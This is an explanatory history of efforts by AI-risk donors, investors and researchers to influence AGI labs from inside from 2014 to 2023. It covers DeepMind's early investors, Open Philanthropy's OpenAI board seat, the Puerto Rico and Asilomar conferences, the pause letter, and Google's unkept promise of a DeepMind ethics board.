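# Influencing AGI labs from inside: funding, board seats and staff placement, 2014 to 2023

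## Why did people worried about AI try to influence the labs from inside?

Between 2014 and 2023, a small network of researchers, donors and investors tried to influence, from inside, the labs that build the most advanced AI systems, because they feared the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some bought shares in DeepMind, in London. Others gave money to OpenAI, in San Francisco, in return for a board seat, brought lab leaders together at private meetings, or took jobs in the labs. This approach, "inside influence", relied on money, formal seats, staff and close relationships rather than law or public pressure. Its strongest formal tool was OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

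### The worry and the people who held it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The programs of the early 2010s were narrow; a chess engine could beat a grandmaster but do nothing else. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind's three founders sought funding in 2010 for a machine that could do anything the brain could do, at a time when few people cared about AI of any kind.

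AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, through accident or misuse. Alignment is the part of that work concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The usual illustration comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* retells it, an imaginary AI told to make as many paper clips as possible might decide that the atoms in human bodies would be better used as raw material. The harm would come from a goal that left out nearly everything the AI's makers cared about, not from malice.

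Two further beliefs turned this from a research problem into a reason to get close to particular companies. One was that a mistake might be permanent, since people can switch off a machine weaker than themselves but perhaps not one that outthinks them. The other was that the builders might not understand their own product. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of the main funders of AI safety, said in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019) that developers might "pull an evolution", throwing enough computing power at a simple algorithm to get AGI without ever learning how it worked. If both beliefs are right, people at the labs make the decisions that matter, before and during construction.

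Tallinn came to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist whose essays on superintelligence he found in 2007 and spent most of a year reading. After the two met for four hours, Tallinn gave 5,000 dollars to Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also gave to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. So did Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whose fears about AI came partly from Bostrom, according to Fortune (2020).

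Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, supplied much of the rest of the network. Its members reason in expected value, multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much it matters. A one per cent chance of a disaster that kills all seven billion people alive in 2014 means 70 million expected deaths, more than almost any ordinary charity could hope to prevent. The calculation depends on the one per cent figure, for which nobody had data. But someone who accepts it will work hard for even a small reduction in the risk, and will prefer problems that few others are working on. Very few people were working on AI safety in 2014.

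There were also few labs to influence, so winning over the field seemed to require persuading only a small number of people. DeepMind said openly that it wanted to build AGI, as did a handful of smaller ventures such as Vicarious, a Californian start-up. Google and Facebook had the money to join them. Musk later testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He was exaggerating, and he was suing a rival at the time, but Google was paying heavily for talent. In 2012 the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students put themselves up for auction, and Google won them for 44 million dollars. As late as 2019, Tallinn named only OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading AGI developers.

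### The early investors in DeepMind

The precedent dates from 2010, when the venture firm of Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, invested 1.4 million pounds in DeepMind and became its first major investor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then the most vocal person warning about AGI, had introduced Thiel to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and so helped to finance the first company that set out to build it. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with a profound effect on Thiel's early AI investments. There is little sign that Thiel meant to supervise DeepMind, and he seems to have backed the idea because it was unfashionable.

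Musk's case is closer to the pattern. Around 2012 he had lunch with Hassabis in the SpaceX cafeteria and explained that a colony on Mars would let people escape the dangers of Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk was speechless and soon invested in Hassabis's lab, breaking his informal rule against putting money into companies he did not run. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had not invested to make a return. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." Hassabis had used the danger of AI to win over Musk, who then saw his stake as a way of watching the lab.

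Tallinn gave the most explicit reason and also held a formal position. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, describing the more than 100 million dollars he had spread over more than 100 start-ups. The idea is that a lab will take somebody's money anyway, and that a worried shareholder is better than an indifferent one. In a comment correcting the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said his fund had joined the second and third rounds, not the first, and ended up with about one per cent of the company. He still sat on the board, and SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography from a Singapore AI conference, lists him as a former investor director.

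These holdings, including Musk's, ended when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after offering 650 million dollars. Musk may have helped bring about the sale. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he drew Google's attention to the company by bragging about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

Musk then helped found OpenAI in late 2015, for reasons that are disputed. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, he testified that the lab existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life-forms, in a 2015 argument. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the testimony. Musk was already worried about AI before that argument, as Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the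 demon’* (2014) had reported the previous October. Metz and colleagues add that he was angry at losing DeepMind. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer suggested in cross-examination that Musk became more concerned about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict does not settle what Musk believed in 2015. He may well have wanted AI to be safe and thought he was the best person to control it. The same ambiguity runs through the whole history of inside influence, because people who want a say for the sake of safety and people who simply want control will ask a lab for much the same things.

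### From access to power

People worried about AI reasoned that access to a lab would give them information, and that information and trust together would let them persuade people there. A board seat would also give them formal power, which they would use when a dangerous decision came.

One reason was that an investor, donor or employee could learn how fast the work was moving, which outsiders in the 2010s could only guess from published papers. When OpenAI was founded, Musk said in an interview quoted by Emerj, a firm that publishes on AI in business, that he would come to the office once a week to learn "whether we are close to something dangerous or not". Altman added in the same interview that oversight of what OpenAI produced would "start just with Elon and me". Emerj asked who had appointed them, an objection that applies to everyone in this report who chose themselves to oversee AI.

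Tallinn's dealings with OpenAI show the limits of persuasion without money or votes, since it depends on the lab's leaders listening. He offered to fund safety research there and met regularly with Dario Amodei, then one of its leading researchers. Fortune counts him among OpenAI's early backers, but Semafor, which interviewed him, reports that he ultimately put no money in. By 2019 he knew the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind well enough to vouch for them as "very competent", but he said it remained to be seen how well their organisations would integrate the work. He had no way to make either lab act on what its safety staff found.

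They wanted board seats because directors can vote, while a lab can ignore even a friendly adviser when it badly wants to do what he advises against. When Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, Tallinn led its first big funding round, which raised $124 million. Instead of joining the board himself, he argued for giving the seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, as someone who would represent Tallinn's concerns.

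The last link is the hardest to judge because nobody can test it beforehand. The person in the seat must still be there when the decision comes, must recognise that it is dangerous even if colleagues see it as a product launch, and must be willing to lose years of goodwill over one vote. Everyone else must then comply. Tallinn's displacement idea avoids these difficulties because a worried shareholder keeps out an indifferent one without having to intervene. But it works only when capital is scarce, and capital was no longer scarce after Google arrived with 650 million dollars.

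### Four routes in, and the alternatives

People who accepted this reasoning had four ways to act on it.

- **Convening** meant gathering lab leaders and researchers at private conferences, where they would hear the case for caution from their peers. It bought access and some persuasion, and no power at all.
- **Negotiated terms** were conditions attached to a deal the other side wanted. DeepMind's founders demanded two from Google: no military use of their technology, and an independent board to oversee AGI.
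- **Donations with seats** exchanged money for a vote. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017 and got a place on its board, which by the foundation's own account mattered more to it than the research the money would pay for.
- **Staff placement** put people who cared about safety into research and policy jobs. They would see more than any director and could object earlier, but they answered to the managers they hoped to influence.

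Starting a new lab, as Musk and later Amodei did, extended the same logic. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people most worried about AI were among the most determined to build it. The standing objection to the strategy is that such engagement may also speed up the race.

The alternatives to influencing labs from inside looked weaker in 2014 than they do now. Regulators had no obvious target, since the systems people were worried about did not exist yet. Musk says he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, though OpenAI's lawyer asked in court whether anyone else had ever described the meeting that way. In 2019 Tallinn wanted governments to prepare to regulate concentrations of computing power, which are hard to hide, but said he was not yet proposing that they regulate them. By 2023 he was calling for a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train new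 models.

Public pressure could work only if the public took the subject seriously, and human extinction caused by AI still sounded like a film plot. The idea also met resistance from people who worried about AI for other reasons. Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, told Popular Science in 2018 that neglecting nearer problems, such as biased algorithms, risked "building a world that we don't want to live in".

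The same donors also funded independent research, and Tallinn spread his giving over 11 organisations. Popular Science lists 10 million dollars from Musk to the Future of Life Institute, 1.6 million from Thiel's foundation to MIRI, and, from Tallinn, more than 600,000 to MIRI, more than 310,000 to Bostrom's institute and close to 200,000 to a Cambridge centre. These gifts total under 13 million dollars, less than a third of what Google paid for Hinton and his two students. Outside researchers also had no frontier systems to study. To a donor who thought AGI might arrive within decades, having a few people inside DeepMind could easily have seemed a better use of money.

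### Three tests

It is hard to tell whether influencing labs from inside works, because both the people who try it and the labs have reasons to say that it does. Tallinn stopped saying so in 2023. The labs he had funded, including Anthropic, declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He complained of a dissonance between private concern and public avoidance of any step that would address it. Agreement in conversation is therefore poor evidence of influence. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 for much the same reasons as his predecessors, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

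Three questions follow from that standard:

1. **Did the lab do something different?** A delayed release counts, as does a changed contract or a new research programme. A sympathetic meeting does not.
2. **Would it have done so anyway?** The benchmark is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention.
3. **Did the arrangement hold when it became costly?** A promise that nobody has yet had a reason to break says little.

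The early DeepMind investments do badly on all three. DeepMind did get unusual conditions from Google, but Metz and colleagues credit them to Hassabis and his co-founders, who had moved in Yudkowsky's circle before they had any investors. The founders would probably have asked for the same terms without Musk's or Tallinn's money. Google's purchase then gave investors cash for the shares that were supposed to keep worried people close to the work.

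### Timeline, 2014 to 2023

- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind and accepts its founders' two conditions.
- **July 2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, brings AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico.
- **August 2015:** DeepMind's ethics board holds its first meeting, at SpaceX.
- **December 2015:** Musk, Altman and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
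- **January 2017:** The Future of Life Institute holds a second conference, at Asilomar in California.
- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy announces its 30-million-dollar grant to OpenAI.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI after failing to win control of it.
- **2019:** OpenAI sets up a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns have a ceiling, and Microsoft invests one billion dollars.
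- **2021:** Amodei and other former OpenAI staff launch Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a six-month pause.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses Altman, and he returns within five days.

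## What did the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences achieve?

The Future of Life Institute started in 2014 as a volunteer group, with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark as its president and Jaan Tallinn among its founders. It owned no shares in a lab and had nobody on a lab's board, so it relied on bringing people together. Its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017 were attended by the heads of leading labs and by people who feared what those labs might build. The Puerto Rico conference led to funding for AI safety research and gave the field some academic standing. The Asilomar conference produced a list of non-binding principles that nearly everyone present supported.

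### A closed weekend in San Juan

About 80 people attended the San Juan conference from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Tallinn helped to pay for it. The organisers put AI builders on the scientific committee, including all three DeepMind founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's research director, Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), one morning covered how and when human-level AI might be created, and Hassabis was a speaker. That afternoon Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Tallinn spoke on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might do so faster and faster. Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky were panellists in the same session. Google's general counsel joined the panel on law.

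The organisers wanted candour, so they kept journalists out and ruled that nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. They had some reason to think that reporters would discourage candour, since a lab scientist who admitted to worrying about superintelligence could expect the story to run with a picture of a killer robot. When the institute announced its first grants that summer, in the week a new *Terminator* film opened, Tegmark complained that the film's scenario distracted from the real issues.

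Secrecy also kept outsiders from holding the lab leaders to anything they had said. The institute later posted slides from most of the speakers, but none from Hassabis or Musk. The main public result was a document for people to sign.

### The open letter and Musk's ten million dollars

That document was an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that AI systems should do what people want and that society should gain from them. The accompanying research agenda covered economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and formal methods (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). DeepMind's founders signed the letter, as did research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and it eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures. It was easy to sign because it committed no company to slow down, and many of the academics who signed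 could hope to do the research.

Musk announced a gift of 10 million dollars to the institute on 15 January, ten days after the conference ended. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the press release, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that the institute chose 37 to share about 7 million dollars over up to three years. Roughly 6 million of that came from Musk's gift, and the institute kept the other 4 million for whichever areas proved most promising.

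The largest award was 1.5 million dollars, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). At the other end, AI Impacts received 49,310 dollars from the institute, which Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, said would pay for one part-time researcher for about a year when combined with a smaller grant. Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, concerned AI systems that learn what people want by watching how they behave. Others dealt with superintelligent systems, AI that can explain its decisions, the economic effects of AI, and keeping weapons under human control. Oxford and Cambridge received funding for a joint policy research centre.

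Open Philanthropy, the programme's other funder, added 1,186,000 dollars after its staff concluded that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals. It regarded the programme as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academics working on AI safety, and it was pleased with the winners. But it found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than it had expected from the institute's figures, and it said it was awkward to rely for information on a partner that was also asking it for money.

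Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning was under-represented. DeepMind had built its reputation on this technique, which uses large artificial neural networks, and OpenAI would later use it to build ChatGPT. The institute had told finalists that requests under 100,000 dollars had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this had deterred some strong teams at leading institutions. If so, the field's first formal grant competition partly missed the kind of AI that the labs were going to build.

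### Did the meeting make safety research respectable?

The applications are better evidence than the signatures, because writing a proposal takes weeks and ties a researcher's reputation to the subject. The winners included the sitting presidents of two of the field's main organizations, Thomas Dietterich of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and Francesca Rossi of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Until then, Tallinn and a few other donors had mostly supported small institutes at the edge of academia, such as MIRI.

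It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the Puerto Rico conference. Horvitz and another member of the organising committee, Bart Selman, had already chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for six months. Musk had been warning the public about AI since the previous year, and CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed the gift. He might have given the money anyway, though he said that the researchers' agreement had moved him. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funding, but far from clear that most would. The conference probably sped up a development that was already coming and brought it funding.

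The Puerto Rico conference also brought together people who mattered later. The guests included Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, who co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, who won one of the grants and later worked at OpenAI. Howie Lempel attended for Open Philanthropy and later reviewed the grant proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, then one of the foundation's technical advisers. In 2017 the foundation's funding gave it a seat on OpenAI's board. Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX in August 2015, and DeepMind's leaders held private talks at Asilomar.

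However, the guest list is weaker evidence of what the conference achieved than it seems. Musk already knew Hassabis, and DeepMind's founders already knew Yudkowsky, so these people would have met anyway. The conference let them meet at a respectable scientific event, which may have made it easier for a Google employee to attend.

### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

The institute chose Asilomar, on the Californian coast, for its next conference because biologists had met there in 1975 to decide how to handle new gene-splicing techniques. The biologists had already suspended some of their experiments, and the US government's main funder of medical research soon made their conclusions a condition of its grants. The AI researchers who met in January 2017 had not suspended any work, and no funder was waiting to enforce what they agreed. There were about 150 of them, according to IIIM, an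 Icelandic research institute whose director attended. Musk and Hassabis came, as did Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were drafted. The organisers gathered opinions from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a list, which they sent to attendees before the meeting and revised heavily based on the replies. At Asilomar, small groups debated each principle, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

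A threshold that high let a little over a tenth of the participants block any sentence, and many participants worked for companies. This affected the wording. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 6, "Safety", asks that AI systems stay safe and secure for as long as they are in use, and that people be able to verify this "where applicable and feasible". The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) does not define corner-cutting or specify who decides what is feasible.

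More than 800 people had signed the principles by the time GeekWire reported on them that month. Signers included Hassabis of DeepMind and Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, so a leader from each of the two labs that most openly sought AGI had endorsed avoiding a race.

Some participants had doubts about the principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed them but told the institute that one bothered him because it warned against assuming any upper limit on what AI might do. He thought this implied that superhuman AI was close, which would distract from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, worried instead that the principles did too little to address advanced AI. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017) called the two principles on transparency "much too narrow", since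 they covered only harm already done and decisions in court, while advanced systems would act in ways too complex for people to follow.

### What the signatories' companies did

The race-avoidance principle had fared badly by 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and Google opened its rival chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. Musk signed a call for a pause in the same month, then announced a new lab, xAI, in July. Labs also made gestures toward cooperation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, but it had not acted on that promise and might well have made it without Asilomar. In July 2023, after the releases, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded a joint forum on safety.

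The safety principle is very hard to break. In 2023 nobody knew how to verify that a large language model was safe, so a developer could release one and truthfully say that verification was not feasible.

Principle 2 called for investment in AI to be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use, but it did not specify a proportion. In April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Tallinn estimated that about a trillion dollars a year went to AI infrastructure and training and under a billion to safety, less than a thousandth as much, though he admitted that the count depends on what qualifies as safety. In an earlier Manifold interview he had called safety research a double-edged sword, because developers soon use almost every advance in it to make their systems more capable. A lab could therefore follow the principle by funding safety research and still speed up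 its development of more capable AI.

The Asilomar principles came closest to becoming law in California. The state legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists all 23, but it is a resolution, which states the legislature's opinion and places no duty on companies.

Tallinn, who knows most of the lab leaders, offered two explanations on Manifold for why they signed the principles. The first is that many sincerely believe AI could go catastrophically wrong. The second is that saying so makes leaders more credible to their staff, who are clever enough to see the danger for themselves, while scoffing at it makes hiring harder. Tallinn thought Mark Zuckerberg had paid enormous sums for researchers at Meta partly because he had scoffed. If Tallinn is right, signing was useful to a lab even if it changed nothing else, so the signatures are weak evidence that the meeting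 influenced anyone.

### The institute goes public

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted one of the Asilomar principles, that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", and said this "is not happening". It described the labs as being in an "out-of-control race" and said decisions about developing such systems must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Several guests at the institute's earlier conferences fitted that description. If the labs would not pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It has more than 31,000 signatures.

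The pause letter was the first time the institute had asked the labs for a major sacrifice, and most of the leaders who had willingly signed its earlier documents did not sign. Sam Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he, Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement from a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Fortune (2023) observed that the statement hardly had more nuance than the pause letter, but had dropped "that contentious pause business". The lab leaders described the danger in stronger terms than they had at Asilomar, but did not go further in saying what they would do about it.

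No pause followed. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) noted after six months that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Tallinn has since said that the organisers debated the terms internally and set a six-month deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. He gave that explanation three years after the event, and it presents a failure as a demonstration, but it fits the letter, which already demanded a moratorium.

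In the same interview, Tallinn said he began by supporting a few niche groups and trying to get academics to take the subject seriously, which was the purpose of the Puerto Rico conference. He and the institute then lobbied legislators, but he said this "really hasn't gone far" with the present US administration, so they now aim to build popular demand for rules. In September 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Well over 100,000 people have signed it.

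Tallinn has not given up on the labs entirely. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of its most capable model, Mythos, and Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not regulate themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in it, he said "Not directly", although he had led Anthropic's first funding round. He added that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do.

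In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves. At Asilomar, Principle 5 had left the task of slowing it to the teams developing the systems.

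## What happened to the ethics board that Google promised DeepMind?

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to create an ethics and safety board to oversee the lab's technology. The board met once, in August 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent about six years asking for a replacement with legal powers, until Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind is a better test than the Asilomar principles of whether a small group of worried people can make a much richer company keep its promises, because Google accepted DeepMind's conditions as part of the purchase, while the people who signed the principles only expressed an intention.

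### The conditions of the sale

Besides money, DeepMind's founders asked for two things, the first of which was a board with a say in how Google would use AGI if DeepMind ever built it. Mustafa Suleyman, who took part in the negotiations, explained why in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind: "we can't just have the Google founders using AGI for their own purposes". The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his ‘poker experience’ to negotiate price* reprints the passage.

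The second condition, in Demis Hassabis's words, was that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

The founders won these terms partly because other companies, including Facebook, wanted to buy DeepMind, and partly through a bluff. Suleyman told Google that DeepMind had more money than any other European start-up without revenue, and that it had the backing of three billionaires: Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the Hong Kong investor Solina Chau. He later admitted that these backers were not necessarily prepared to fight for DeepMind's independence. According to *The control key* (2023), a Time article about Musk, he had invested 5 million dollars, less than one per cent of what Google offered for the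 company. His name may have helped the founders more than his shares did.

Google did not mention the board when it announced the purchase. *Deep mind* (2018), a copy of a Guardian article, recounts that the public learned of the board through a leak to The Information, an industry news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as evidence that the company was leading on ethics, but they would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or even whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times and got one answer on the record.

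In 2014 Google appointed a public panel of experts to advise it on Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask search engines to remove links about them. Google named the members and opened their meetings, according to a 2015 article on Madan, an Israeli website. Reporters also asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the DeepMind board's members without oversight. He replied that he had said exactly the same thing to Larry Page, according to Nature World News (2016).

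The secrecy made the promise hard to enforce. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping it. The founders could tell, but they would have had to accuse their own employer. Musk, Tallinn and the other shareholders had been bought out and no longer had any standing in the matter.

### One meeting at SpaceX

Page, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among those at the August 2015 meeting at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues describe a disagreement there over whether the board had a problem to solve. Suleyman warned that AI would destroy jobs and that an angry public would blame Google. Schmidt and Page, who controlled the company, thought these worries were overblown, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. According to *The control key*, Musk left believing that the board was worthless.

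Four months later Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its first donors. Two members of the group that was supposed to oversee DeepMind were now backing a rival, and Google would have struggled to brief them on its most sensitive research. The founders had wanted people who understood AGI, took it seriously and did not depend on Google. Such people were rare in 2015, and several were about to start or fund their own labs.

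The board also had nothing pressing to decide. In 2016 Suleyman said that it would concentrate on fully general-purpose learning systems, and that the risks it had been meant to address were decades away. A board that waits for AGI can go years without a reason to meet, and it may stop existing unless somebody has the right to call a meeting. This seems to be what happened. Neither the board's beginning nor its end was announced.

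### Project Mario

The founders wanted a structure that Google could not let lapse in the same way. Mallaby's book reconstructs the negotiations, code-named Project Mario, and the business magazine Colossus published that part in March 2026. Until then, most of what the public knew came from Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal. The *Book Review* of Mallaby's work rates it a very good history of DeepMind, but his account of the talks draws on the memories of Hassabis and Suleyman, who both had reason to show that they had tried hard.

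The central proposal was a 3-3-3 board, with three members appointed by DeepMind, three appointed by Alphabet, and three from outside both companies. Alphabet would have lost its final say, because if the two companies disagreed, either would have needed at least two of the outsiders to reach a five-vote majority.

The idea was plausible because Google had reorganised itself in 2015 under Alphabet, a new parent company that held several ventures as separate businesses, and DeepMind could have become another. By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, which summarises the main points of a deal before lawyers turn it into a binding contract.

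Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected that AI was central to Google. Unlike a separate company for self-driving cars or medical research, which would not affect Google's main business, a separate DeepMind would put the technology on which he was staking the company's future under a board he could not control.

The founders then planned to leave with 5 billion dollars in pledges from outside investors, and Hoffman offered 1 billion. Metz and colleagues date the attempt to 2017 and report that Google responded by raising the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff. The founders stayed. In the same year, OpenAI's founders were quarrelling over who should control their lab, which needed billions of dollars.

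The next plan would have kept Google's funding but made DeepMind a different kind of company, which the founders called a "global interest company". The term had no settled legal meaning, but the plan's purpose matches what the Wall Street Journal reported. According to the summary of that report in Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's managers wanted a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

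A second term sheet, in 2018, provided for 15 billion dollars over ten years. This was an average of 1.5 billion dollars a year, more than twice DeepMind's losses in 2019, which reached 477 million pounds, or about 660 million dollars. On paper, the founders were close to getting independence and enough money to operate on their own.

DeepMind never got a contract protecting its autonomy. Google called off the talks in 2021, and a council made up mostly of senior Google executives was to review DeepMind's work in future, as The Verge noted from Olson's reporting. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. It did, but Google could now end that autonomy whenever it wished.

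Mallaby's book and the Wall Street Journal agree on the aim of the talks and how they ended, and the book adds that the two sides twice reached written terms. Google may have meant to honour those terms and then changed its mind as AI became more valuable, or it may have found that negotiating was an easy way to keep its researchers. The published record fits either explanation.

### Why DeepMind could not force a deal

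DeepMind's only real threat was to leave with its researchers. This would have hurt Google, particularly after March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go and made the lab famous. Hoffman's offer showed that at least one rich person would fund the lab if it left.

But a fresh start would have been difficult. Employment contracts restricted the founders and their staff, and Google owned the intellectual property, so anyone who left would have had to rebuild without the old code and patents. Money was an even bigger obstacle. Five billion dollars would have covered DeepMind's losses at the 2019 level for about seven and a half years, but 4 billion of it had to come from people other than Hoffman, and the cost of training leading systems was about to rise steeply. Google could absorb any increase, but a new company would have had to raise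 more money.

Delay also favoured Google. While the lawyers exchanged drafts, DeepMind's researchers kept working for Google, which owned everything they produced, so Pichai lost very little by waiting. The founders were losing the years when their bargaining position was strongest, and Google could weaken the threat further by offering better pay to the people whose departure would have made it serious.

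The founders also could not easily make a credible threat to resign. They wanted a say over AGI because they thought they would handle it more carefully than others. If they resigned, Google would still have had the technology and would have lost its most worried managers. Pichai could see this as easily as they could. Any group that relies on inside influence will have the same problem, because an employer who knows that people stay for the good they do inside will doubt that they would leave.

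DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before they signed in January 2014, when Google wanted the company but did not yet own it. They used that leverage to get Google to agree to an ethics board. They do not seem to have settled who would sit on it, what powers it would have or how often it would meet, and they spent the next six years on those points.

Google had its own reasons to resist. Under a 3-3-3 board with the funding proposed in 2018, Alphabet would have provided the money and held a third of the votes. Pichai answered to Alphabet's shareholders, but the outside directors would have answered to no particular group and could have blocked a product Google depended on. The SpaceX meeting had shown that an eminent outsider might soon become a competitor. Suleyman's question about who had the right to choose the members also applied to his own proposal, because the public would have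 had no part in appointing the three outsiders who would have decided every dispute.

### Two panels that Google closed in 2019

Google's experience with outside advisers got worse while the talks were under way. In 2016 DeepMind started a health unit that worked with Britain's National Health Service, and it set up a panel of outsiders with authority to review that unit only. This was the most open oversight DeepMind ever had, with named members who published reports. In late 2018 Google decided to move the unit's main product into its own health division. In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel after disagreements over its effectiveness, according to Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*.

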